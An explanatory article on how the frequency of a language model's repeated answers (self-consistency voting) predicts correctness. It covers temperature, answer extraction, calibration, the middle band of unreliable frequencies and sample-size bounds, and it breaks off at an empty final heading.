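# Answer frequency as a predictor of correctness in language models

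## What is counted when a model answers the same question many times

Answer frequency is the share of a language model's responses to one question that end in the same final answer. A language model is a program that continues text. It chooses its words partly at random, so asking it the same question again often produces a different response, and sometimes a different answer. If 60 out of 64 responses to an algebra problem end in 12, that answer has a frequency of 94%. Anyone who can ask the question repeatedly can measure this without knowing the correct answer or looking inside the model. Frequent answers are right more often than rare ones, so frequency helps predict correctness, though it fails much more in some cases than in others. Most of the direct measurements come from mathematics problems and from open models (ones anybody can download) with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Those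 models are small by the standards of 2026, and the largest models may behave differently.

### Why the responses differ

A model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws the next token at random according to them, appends it and repeats. An early draw can change the rest of the response. For example, a solution that starts by factoring an equation will go through different intermediate steps from one that starts by trying small numbers, and the two may or may not reach the same answer.

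Temperature sets how random the draws are. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before converting to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. The first token has a probability of 73% at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$, and 62% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 100%, and by convention a temperature of zero means always choosing that token (greedy decoding). In theory, every run then gives the same response, so there is no point in counting repetitions.

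In practice, even greedy decoding can produce different responses to the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". They differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order varied with how many other requests the server was handling. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical. Because this variation depends on the server's load, it is no substitute for sampling at a positive temperature.

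Temperature changes the probability of each answer, so an answer's frequency depends on the temperature as well as the model and the prompt. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, describe a problem from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, which a model solved in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. This is weak evidence on its own, since a true rate of 2 in 1,024 would produce no successes about one time in seven. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, provide stronger evidence from four models, with typically 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the chance of a correct answer had a single peak, either at zero or at some positive temperature, and the location of the peak varied by question. Averaging across questions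 hides this variation because easy questions dominate the mean, and Wu and colleagues found almost the same mean accuracy at every temperature they compared.

Users of commercial models often cannot choose the temperature. Amazon Web Services' model page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that this Anthropic model of June 2026 accepts, and a user's error message in the developer-forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows OpenAI's interface rejecting a request for 0.1. Much of the research on answer frequency uses 0.6 or 0.7, so nobody can repeat it exactly on such models.

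### From responses to answers

Two responses of several hundred words almost never match word for word, so researchers compare only where they end up. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the procedure as

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{Extract}(y^k) = a\right)$$

where $y^1, \ldots, y^N$ are the responses, Extract is a rule that pulls out the final answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The sum counts how many responses end in $a$, and the arg max picks the answer with the highest count.

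The rule for extracting an answer from a response depends on the task. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used prompts that led models to end with "The answer is", and for arithmetic took the first number after those words. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) took the answer from inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command, which draws a box around the final result. For multiple-choice questions, the rule returns a letter. A response that reaches its length limit before giving an answer yields nothing to extract. Researchers can choose whether to include such responses in the total, and including them slightly lowers every answer's frequency.

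Extraction keeps only the final answer, so a valid derivation and a lucky guess that reach the same answer each add one to its count. This matters most for answers that turn up rarely. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312, some questions that had looked unsolvable began to show correct final answers, but a second model that checked the reasoning marked those solutions invalid.

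The next step is to merge different forms of the same answer, because a program that compares characters will count "1/2" and "0.5" separately. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, convert numbers to a common format so that 26 and 26.00 count as one answer. Merging can change which answer wins a vote. If 28 responses give one half, 15 as a fraction and 13 as a decimal, a rival answer with 18 will beat both forms unless they are merged.

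Free-text answers are harder to count because "Queens, New York" and "New York City" can describe the same birthplace, and no simple rule can detect this. One remedy is to group responses by meaning, using another model to judge which are equivalent. Computer programs can be run on the same inputs and grouped by their outputs. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, skip the grouping. They put all the responses into one prompt and ask the model which is most consistent with the rest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this method reached 90.2% accuracy with Google's PaLM 2-L, against 90.4% for ordinary counting. However, it returns only a choice, with no frequency to interpret.

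### Counts, frequencies and pass rates

A *sample* (or rollout) is one complete response drawn at random from the model for a given question. The *answer count* is the number of samples that end in the same answer after merging, and the *answer frequency*, or vote share, is that count divided by the number of samples. The *majority answer* is the one with the highest count, even if it has no more than half of the samples. "Plurality answer" would be more exact, and some papers use it, but "majority answer" is the usual term.

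If a model answers a question 64 times, it might give answer A 28 times, B 18 times, C 6 times, and twelve other answers once each. There are then fifteen distinct answers, and A is the majority answer, with 44% of the samples. These counts alone don't show which answer is correct, or whether any of them is.

Two further quantities do require the correct answer. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single sample is right, and *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If a single sample succeeds with probability $P$, then pass@k is $1-(1-P)^k$. With $N$ samples in hand, $C$ of them correct, the usual estimate is

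$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $N$ are all wrong. The table applies it to the example, under each assumption about which answer is correct.

| Answer | Count | Frequency (equals estimated pass@1 if this answer is right) | Pass@8 if this answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 43.8% | 99.3% |
| B | 18 | 28.1% | 94.1% |
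| C | 6 | 9.4% | 56.7% |
| Any one of the twelve singles | 1 | 1.6% | 12.5% |

If B is right, eight samples will almost certainly include a correct answer, but the majority vote over all 64 is still wrong. A high pass@k means that a correct answer is likely to be among the k samples. To find it, someone needs a way to check answers, such as a set of software tests, and not just a count of how often each one appears.

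### Any answer, or the winning answer

Papers on this subject plot correctness against "frequency", which can mean one of two things. In some plots, each distinct answer is a data point, so the example contributes fifteen points. Yu, He and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, where they draw 64 samples per question and group all the answers by how often they occur. In other plots, each question contributes a single point, the share of its majority answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks that share during training and separately tracks whether the majority answer is correct.

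The difference between plotting all answers and plotting only majority answers is easy to miss, but it changes the result. B has a frequency of 28% and is the second most common answer. On another question, an answer with the same frequency could be the most common by far, if the other 46 samples all differed from one another. A plot of all answers averages these two cases, while a plot of majority answers includes only the second. An answer with more than half of the samples is always the majority answer, so the two curves must agree above 50%.

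Arithmetic alone also makes rare answers look bad in an all-answers plot. If the question has one correct answer, at most one of the twelve answers that appeared only once can be right. Their success rate on this question therefore can't exceed about 8% for any model, while the majority answer has no such limit.

### Three uses of one number

Ranking the answers to one question by frequency works if the correct answer is usually the most frequent one. Only the order matters, because counts of 28 and 18 lead to the same choice as counts of 60 and 1.

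If a model gives answer A in 44% of its responses to a question, that share measures how often the model produces A. Treating it as a 44% chance that A is correct assumes calibration, meaning that among all answers with a share near 44%, about 44% are right. The actual proportion could be 70% or 20%, and measuring it requires questions with known answers.

Someone running a model might also use agreement to decide which answers to trust, accepting the majority answer when agreement is high and passing the question to a person when it is low. Arana and colleagues tested this on 130 prompts with four OpenAI and Anthropic models, taking five samples each and measuring disagreement by the entropy of the answers (zero when all five agree, highest when all five differ). When a wrong majority answer was randomly paired with a right one, the wrong one had more disagreement 64% to 80% of the time,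 depending on the model, with ties counted as half. Chance would give 50%, so disagreement does help predict errors, but imperfectly. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which the top answer's share must be both high and well above the second-highest. This is meant to exclude splits like 28 to 18. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models on hard science problems, agreement among a few samples failed to identify the questions on which voting helps.

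Success at one of these uses does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 80% of questions, regardless of what share of the samples agree with it. Voting would work well, but the share would not help identify the 20% of questions where the majority answer is wrong.

### Origin and present use

The practice goes back to Wang and colleagues at Google, who called it self-consistency. The usual method had been to ask a model for step-by-step working and decode greedily. Wang and colleagues instead drew 40 samples and took the most frequent answer, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree in their results more often than faulty ones do. With PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the response gave only 59.9%. Adjusting that probability for the response's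 length gave 74.1%, about the same as counting every vote equally.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reports, among its additional studies, that the percentage of samples matching the majority answer on GSM8K was "highly correlated with accuracy". It suggests using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The correlation applies to majority answers on one set of school math problems. The paper also notes that its method of choosing the majority answer works only where answers come from a fixed set, unless someone defines a good measure of agreement for free text.

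In 2026 voting is still one of the simplest and most common ways to use extra computing time on a question, though it now helps less on easy ones. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that with newer models the gains level off early and sometimes reverse at high sample counts, and recommends reserving the method for hard problems. Voting is also the baseline for more elaborate methods. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) scores rival methods by how many wrong majority answers they correct and how many right ones they replace with wrong ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared plain voting with confidence-weighted alternatives in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat it after correction for the number of comparisons.

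Newer methods use the counts to train the model. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has no correct answer to check against, so it uses the majority answer instead and rewards the samples that match it. Yu and colleagues use the count of every answer, not just the most common one, to decide which samples to train on.

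## Correctness at low, middle and high frequencies

Yu and colleagues measured the proportion of correct answers at each count out of 64. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, answers with low counts were mostly wrong and those with high counts were mostly right. In between, the proportion rose steeply but unevenly from one count to the next. This range, where answers are neither mostly right nor mostly wrong, is the *middle band*.

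Yu and colleagues' plots for MATH-500 cover two small models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B specializes in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-3B is a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. In training, Yu and colleagues sampled the first at temperature 1.0 and the second at 0.6, and they probably used the same settings to measure frequency. If so, the two curves are not strictly comparable, because a higher temperature usually spreads the samples over more answers and makes a count of, say, 40 harder to reach. Each plot shows a raw estimate for each count and a smoothed line whose points depend mainly on nearby estimates. There is no table of values, so "mostly right" could mean 85% or 97%.

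Yu and colleagues give the most specific numbers in a second check, on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. They found the same pattern and describe counts up to 5 out of 64 (about 8%) and from 45 upward (about 70%) as "relatively reliable". For the low counts, this means that the answers are reliably wrong. The middle band runs from 6 to 44, which covers 39 of the 64 possible counts. Its width doesn't mean that most answers fall in it, since a hard problem can produce dozens of answers that appear only once or twice.

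### Majority answers alone

The MATH-500 and AIME plots include every distinct answer, whereas *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) plots only majority answers. It uses 64 samples per question from DAPO-MATH, a large collection of math problems, and compares the majority answer's accuracy with the number of samples that gave that answer. The models were Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B with further training. For both, accuracy rose with the size of the majority and fell sharply where the majority was small. It also stayed well below pass@64, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, so the correct answer was often present but outvoted.

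The relation has the same direction in both papers, across different models and problem sets and for both ways of plotting it. But both papers used math problems with open-ended answers, and the relation is much weaker on multiple-choice science questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. It drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 and grouped the questions by the share of samples that gave the majority answer.

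| Share of samples behind the majority answer | Qwen2.5-7B: majority answers right | Llama-3-8B: majority answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to just under 50% | 33.9% of 56 | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50% to just under 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

For Qwen, only the top group stood out, and even there the majority answer was wrong almost half the time. For Llama, the share made no visible difference. The paper emphasizes that Llama's top group was less accurate than its bottom group, but that finding rests on 10 right answers out of 35. The 95% interval around that proportion is about 16% to 45%, which is consistent with accuracy falling, staying flat or rising moderately as the share increases. A single Llama sample was also right only 27.3% of the time, close to the 25% expected from a random choice.

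The number of possible answers affects what a frequency means. With four options, the most common answer's share can't fall below 25%, and a model that guesses at random will still give each option about 16 times in 64 samples. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two random guesses would almost never match, and 16 matching answers would be strong evidence of something other than chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares the two formats using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. Across six combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, which has four options, and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, and it was higher on AIME for every combination.

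### Why the curve is steepest in the middle

Yu and colleagues explain the shape of their curve with Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be an answer's frequency, $C$ the event that the answer is right, and $\bar{C}$ the event that it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives $P(C \mid x) = p(x \mid C)\,P(C)/p(x)$, and the same formula holds for $\bar{C}$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $p(x)$:

$$\frac{P(C \mid x)}{P(\bar{C} \mid x)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\bar{C})} \times \frac{p(x \mid C)}{p(x \mid \bar{C})}$$

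The left side is the posterior odds that an answer with frequency $x$ is right. These equal the prior odds (the ratio of right to wrong answers in the whole pool) times the likelihood ratio (how common frequency $x$ is among right answers, divided by how common it is among wrong ones).

Suppose 30% of the pooled answers are right, and that 10% of right answers but only 1% of wrong answers have a count near 40. The prior odds that an answer is right are 3 to 7 and the likelihood ratio is 10, so the posterior odds are 30 to 7, and an answer with a count near 40 is right about 81% of the time. The likelihood ratio is far below one at low counts, which are much more common among wrong answers, and far above one at high counts, which are much more common among right answers.

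The steepness follows from how odds convert to probabilities. Write $p$ for $P(C \mid x)$ and $L$ for the logarithm of the posterior odds, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-L})$. Differentiating gives $dp/dL = p(1-p)$. The prior odds do not depend on $x$, so only the likelihood ratio contributes to the change in $L$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d}{dx}\log\frac{p(x \mid C)}{p(x \mid \bar{C})}$$

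The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and is below 0.05 at $p = 0.95$. If six more matching samples double the odds that an answer is correct, they raise a 50% chance to 67%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. The curve is therefore steepest near 50% if the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises at a fairly even rate, but it could be steepest elsewhere if the logarithm rises much faster there.

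This "middle" is the middle of the probability scale, so it can lie at any frequency. Even where the curve is steep, someone who knew it exactly could read off the chance that an answer with a given count is correct. But a count is only an estimate, and another 64 samples would give a somewhat different one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* points out that the majority answer in a sample can even differ from the population majority, the answer that would be most common with unlimited sampling. On a steep curve, a small error in the count makes a large difference to the estimated chance.

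### A likelihood ratio of one

Yu and colleagues argue that right and wrong answers have overlapping distributions in the middle band, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the posterior probability is near the decision boundary. The last step does not follow, because a ratio of one leaves the prior odds unchanged. Frequency then carries no information about correctness, and an answer is exactly as likely to be right as one picked at random from the pool. That chance is one half if half of the pooled answers are right, but one tenth if a tenth of them are.

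The paper's own accuracy figures show how much this matters. If each sample counts once, the share of right answers in the pool is the model's pass@1. Before any further training, that was 53.2% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-3B, close enough to one half for the argument to work. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it was 32.7%, so a ratio of one would mean a chance of about one third. On the 2024 AIME problems the figures were 4.4% and 7.7%. At those rates an answer needs a likelihood ratio of about 22 or 12 just to reach even odds. (The full set of 933 problems may be easier than the 2024 ones.)

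Another difficulty is that the size of the ratio depends on what goes into the pool. Suppose 100 questions with 64 samples each produce 1,000 distinct answers, of which 80 are right. Those 80 account for half of the 6,400 samples. Ten of the distinct answers appear 20 times each, and four of those ten are right.

- If each distinct answer enters the pool once, 8% of the pool is right. A count of 20 occurs in 4 of 80 right answers and 6 of 920 wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.7.
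- If each sample enters the pool once, 50% of the pool is right. The same count covers 80 of 3,200 right samples and 120 of 3,200 wrong ones, which gives a ratio of about 0.67.

Both methods give the same posterior, in which an answer with a count of 20 is right 40% of the time. But the ratio equals one at a different count in each method, so that point can't mark the middle band. Defining the band by the posterior itself, such as the counts at which 20% to 80% of answers are right, avoids this problem.

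### How the band moves when questions get harder

With that definition, the band's position depends on the prior odds. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that the likelihood ratio equals one at a count of 24 and doubles with every six additional matching samples. The last three columns differ only in the share of right answers in the pool.

| Count out of 64 | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right if 1 in 2 pooled answers is right | If 1 in 5 is right | If 1 in 17 is right |
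|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/4 | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| 24 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 36 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 48 | 16 | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| 60 | 64 | 98% | 94% | 80% |

The band runs from 12 to 36 in the first case, from 24 to 48 in the second and from 36 to 60 in the third. An answer that appears 36 times is therefore fairly safe in the first case but probably wrong in the third, even though the model's samples look the same. A cutoff like the 45 out of 64 on AIME is specific to one combination of model, temperature and question set, and anyone applying it to other questions needs to check it on them.

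Real questions won't follow the table exactly, because difficulty also changes the likelihoods. On harder questions, the right answer tends to appear in fewer samples, so high counts are rarer among right answers. If many samples contain the same mistake, high counts also become more common among wrong answers. Both changes lower the likelihood ratio at high counts and move the band further up. If the wrong answers vary instead, a moderately high count is still good evidence that an answer is right, even on hard questions.

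*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the share of questions with a wrong majority answer on several benchmarks and found that it rose sharply with difficulty. The measurement combines majorities of every size, so it does not show at which answer frequencies the wrong majority answers occur.

### What arithmetic imposes

Some of the curve's shape would appear with any model, because at most one of a question's distinct answers can be right. If all 64 samples differ, each answer has a frequency of 1.6%, and at most 1.6% of them are right. If the samples split evenly between two answers, each has a frequency of 50%, and across many such questions at most half of the answers are right. In general, when every answer to a question has the same count, the share that is right can't exceed their frequency.

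When a model's samples split unevenly, the more common answer can be right more often than its frequency, but less common answers must then be right less often than theirs. Suppose the samples divide 40 to 24 on each of 100 questions, giving the two answers frequencies of 62.5% and 37.5%. If the more common answer is right on 80 of the questions, the other can be right on at most 20. Any model that is usually right when most of its samples agree should therefore produce an S-shaped curve, with rare answers below the line of perfect calibration and common answers above it.

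If every response yields an answer, the frequencies of the distinct answers to a question add up to 100%, and at most one of those answers is correct. Across a question set, the average frequency of the distinct answers is therefore at least as high as the proportion of them that are correct. The two are equal only if the model gave the correct answer at least once for every question. If the model never answers one of the questions correctly, a plot of all the distinct answers cannot show perfect calibration.

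These arithmetic limits do not apply to a plot of majority answers. Yu, Su and colleagues found that small majorities were much less accurate than large ones, so that difference reflects the models and the problems.

### Uncertain, noisy or miscalibrated

Calling the middle band "unreliable" can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

A middle frequency can mean that an answer is about as likely to be right as wrong. If answers that appear in 50% of samples are right half the time, their frequency is calibrated, meaning that it matches their probability of being correct. Someone choosing between answers can use that probability, and someone who needs a dependable answer knows to look elsewhere. Such answers are poor training targets, since half of the pseudo-labels (model answers that the training process treats as correct) would be wrong. Better calibration wouldn't help, because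 the probability is already accurate.

"Unreliable" can also mean that the estimates are scattered. Yu and colleagues describe correctness in the middle band as highly unstable, and some of that instability may come from having few answers to measure. At most two answers to a question can have a count of 22 or more, because three would need at least 66 samples and each question has only 64. MATH-500 has 500 questions, so it can yield at most 1,000 such answers, spread over 43 possible counts, and easy questions put many of them near 64. That could leave around ten answers at a typical middle count. If each of the ten has a 50% chance of being right, the observed proportion has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so neighboring estimates of 35% and 65% would not be surprising even if the underlying curve were smooth. With a 95% chance each, the standard deviation would be only 7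 points, so the scatter would look worst in the middle even if every count had equally many answers.

Real differences between questions are another possible source of scatter. Answers at 50% frequency might be right 90% of the time in algebra and 10% of the time in geometry. The pooled figure would still be 50%, but someone who knew the subject could predict correctness far better than chance. A larger question set would reduce the scatter from small numbers but not the difference between subjects. The check on 933 problems nearly doubles the number of questions, but AIME is harder than MATH-500 and may have fewer answers at high counts.

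Finally, "unreliable" can mean miscalibrated. If answers with a frequency of 50% are right only 20% of the time, their correctness is fairly predictable, since most are wrong, but their frequency greatly overstates their chance of being right. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured miscalibration in nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took one response and calculated the share of 100 further responses that agreed with it. They sorted the results by this frequency into twelve equal-sized groups and compared each group's frequency with its accuracy. The average gap was 3.7 percentage points on math problems and 14.4 points on general question answering.

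The math result fits a middle band that is uncertain but calibrated, though it isn't strong evidence for one. Eight of the nine models were right on GSM8K more than 86% of the time, so most of the twelve equal-sized groups will hold answers that nearly all the samples agree on, and a large error in the middle would barely affect the average. The question-answering result may exaggerate the gap, because Zollo and colleagues used a language model to decide whether two responses agreed in meaning but scored correctness by comparing strings of text. A correct answer in unexpected wording could therefore count as frequent and wrong.

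Answer frequency can be lower or higher than accuracy. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) examined votes by a panel of models instead of repeated samples from one. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA and on GSM8K, the vote share tended to be lower than the panel's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it tended to be higher. How the models exchanged messages before voting also changed the pattern, even on the same questions.

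High frequencies can be miscalibrated too. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 had an average majority share of 89% on GPQA Diamond, but its majority answers were right only 48% of the time. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, the range that looks safest on the MATH-500 curves, 48% were wrong. The figure was 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning.

With enough questions of the right kind and their correct answers, one can correct miscalibration by replacing each answer frequency with the accuracy observed at that frequency. For GPT-4.1, this would replace frequencies of "at least 80%" with 52%, a more accurate estimate but too low to be a reason to trust those answers.

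### Equal counts, unequal chances

An answer that appears in 18 of 64 samples can be the runner-up or the clear winner, and its chance of being correct can be quite different in the two cases. If another answer appears in 28 samples and is correct in 55% of such splits, the runner-up is correct in at most 45%, and in fewer if both are sometimes wrong. When the other 46 samples all differ from one another, no single alternative has a large share of the probability of being correct.

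That seems to favor the clear winner, but a question that produces 46 other answers is probably difficult for the model, which lowers the chance that any of them is right. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the questions. Comparing the curves from Yu and colleagues with those from *RESTRAIN* can't show which is larger, since they come from different models and problems. A direct test would use one model and one set of questions, and plot accuracy at each count separately for majority answers and runners-up.

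Pooling easy and hard questions similarly hides the difference in accuracy between them. Suppose the majority answer is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 20% of the time on hard ones, whatever its share of the samples. The share then doesn't help predict correctness within either group. But easy questions tend to produce large majorities. If 90 of 100 large majorities and 10 of 100 small majorities come from easy questions, 83% of the large majorities and 27% of the small ones are right. Accuracy rises steeply with share in the pooled data only because large majorities include more easy questions.

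Such a curve would still be useful for the same mix of questions when no one knows which are hard. It would fail on a set of only hard questions. The nearly flat results for Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond look like an example, but they don't prove it, because the groups were small and the questions varied in difficulty. Plotting separate curves for questions of similar difficulty would show how much of the rise remains.

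*When Self-Consistency Backfires* measured this effect with another signal. For each response from Qwen2.5-7B, the study recorded how strongly the model preferred the option letter it wrote over the next most likely one. With responses to all 198 questions pooled, this preference exceeded a fixed threshold in 82.0% of correct responses and 76.2% of incorrect ones, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Between correct and incorrect responses to the same question, the average difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2). The strength of the preference therefore helped slightly to predict which questions the model would get right, but did not detectably help to choose among its conflicting answers to a question.

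## How many samples a frequency estimate needs

The majority answer among 64 samples can be wrong for two reasons. The model may give the right answer most often in the long run but have produced an unlucky set of samples, or the answer it gives most often in the long run may itself be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls the first problem finite-sample variation and the second population-majority bias. Drawing more samples reduces the variation but not the bias.

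### Variation and bias

The paper works this out for a question with only two possible answers and an odd number of samples $m$, so that ties can't occur. Let $V$ be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the population majority, and let $B$ be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. The chance $U$ that the sampled majority is wrong is then

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V)$$

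The vote fails when the samples depart from a correct population majority or agree with a wrong one. The formula needs the two-answer assumption because, with three or more answers, a sample that differs from a wrong population majority may be another wrong answer.

Write $g$ for the distance between the population majority's true share and one half. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, gives

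$$V \le e^{-2mg^2}$$

With 64 samples, the bound is 28% for a true split of 60 to 40 ($g = 0.1$) and 0.6% for a split of 70 to 30 ($g = 0.2$). It is very loose, since the exact binomial probabilities, counting a tie as half an error, are about 5% and 0.04%. But it does show how the number of samples needed grows as $g$ shrinks. Because $g$ is squared in the bound, halving $g$ takes about four times as many samples to reach the same bound. A bound of 1% takes 58 samples at $g = 0.2$, 231 at $g = 0.1$ and 922 at $g = 0.05$.

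If the 60% answer is instead the wrong one, a single sample is right 40% of the time, but the majority of 64 samples is right only about 5% of the time, and that figure goes to zero as the number of samples grows. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the same for any number of possible answers. If the most likely answer is wrong but the model sometimes gives the right one, voting accuracy tends to zero while pass@k tends to 100%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* defines this effect as a 64-sample vote having lower expected accuracy than one sample.

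As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a test therefore approaches the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is right. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) estimated that limit for eleven open models, using at least 80 responses per question. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 76% with one sample and 85% with a vote of five, and the estimated limit was 90%. Five samples included a right answer about 91% of the time, so a judge that always picked it out would do about as well as voting over unlimited samples.

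The votes alone can't show whether an error comes from sampling variation or bias. A wrong answer with a true share of 95% has almost no finite-sample variation, so its majority looks as solid as a correct answer's. "On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning" therefore treats bias as detectable only with outside supervision. Its experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 83 competition problems, using 16, 32 and 64 samples per question. With more samples, the accuracy of the majority answers fluctuated less from step to step, which gives the theory limited support.

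### How far a count can move

The count of an answer with true share $p$ in $m$ samples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$. With 64 samples and a share of one half, the standard deviation is 4 counts, or 6.25 percentage points, and about 97% of runs produce a count between 24 and 40. With the same number of samples and a share of 90%, it is 2.4 counts. Estimating a share near one half to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 samples.

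So counts are noisiest in the middle of the range, where the correctness curve also tends to be steepest. Two runs of 64 samples on the same question typically differ there by five or six counts. In the invented table of the previous section, six more counts doubled the odds that an answer was right. Noise can also move an answer across a cutoff. Yu and colleagues put the start of the reliable range on AIME at 45 out of 64. An answer with a true share of 70% has an expected count of 44.8, so it reaches that cutoff in about half of runs.

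For voting, what matters is the lead. Answer A had 28 samples and answer B had 18 in the earlier example. The two counts are not independent, since a sample that goes to A can't go to B, and the variance of their difference is

$$m\left[p_A + p_B - (p_A - p_B)^2\right]$$

With the observed shares, the variance is 44.4 and the standard deviation is 6.7, so the lead of 10 is 1.5 standard deviations. If the true shares equaled the observed ones, B would lead in a new set of 64 samples about one time in fifteen. If A and B were actually equally common, one of them would still lead by ten or more about one time in six. A majority answer like this one is a reasonable guess at the population majority, but it could be wrong.

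### When there are more than two answers

A's share of 44% is below one half, so we can't use the distance $g$ here. With many possible answers, we use the gap between the shares of the two most common ones instead. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows as $1/(p_1-p_2)^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true shares of the most common and second most common answers. With only two answers, the gap is $2g$, so the number of samples grows as $1/g^2$, as in Hoeffding's bound.

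Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give a tighter version. The chance that the vote misses the population majority falls roughly as

$$e^{-m(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2}$$

The square roots come from a Chernoff argument. Each sample scores $-1$ if it goes to the leader, $+1$ if it goes to the runner-up and $0$ otherwise, so the runner-up has caught up if the total after $m$ samples is at least zero. For any $t > 0$, the chance of that is at most the $m$-th power of $p_1e^{-t} + p_2e^{t} + (1-p_1-p_2)$. The best choice of $t$ reduces this expression to $1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2$, which is at most $e^{-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2}$. Feng and colleagues extend the argument to long lists of rare answers by grouping those answers together. In four combinations of model and benchmark, they found that questions with a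 larger value of $(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2$ settled faster, with correlations of 0.86 to 1.00, and that errors fell somewhat faster than the bound guarantees.

*When More Sampling Hurts* summarizes the speed differently, by an "effective number of answers", $1/\sum_a p_a^2$. This can mislead because distributions with the same effective number can settle at very different speeds. Two answers at 50% each have an effective number of 2, and one answer at 70%, another at 10% and a long tail of rare ones have an effective number of almost exactly 2. The 70% answer takes a safe lead within a handful of samples, while the even split never settles on one answer.

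### What two labeled calls reveal

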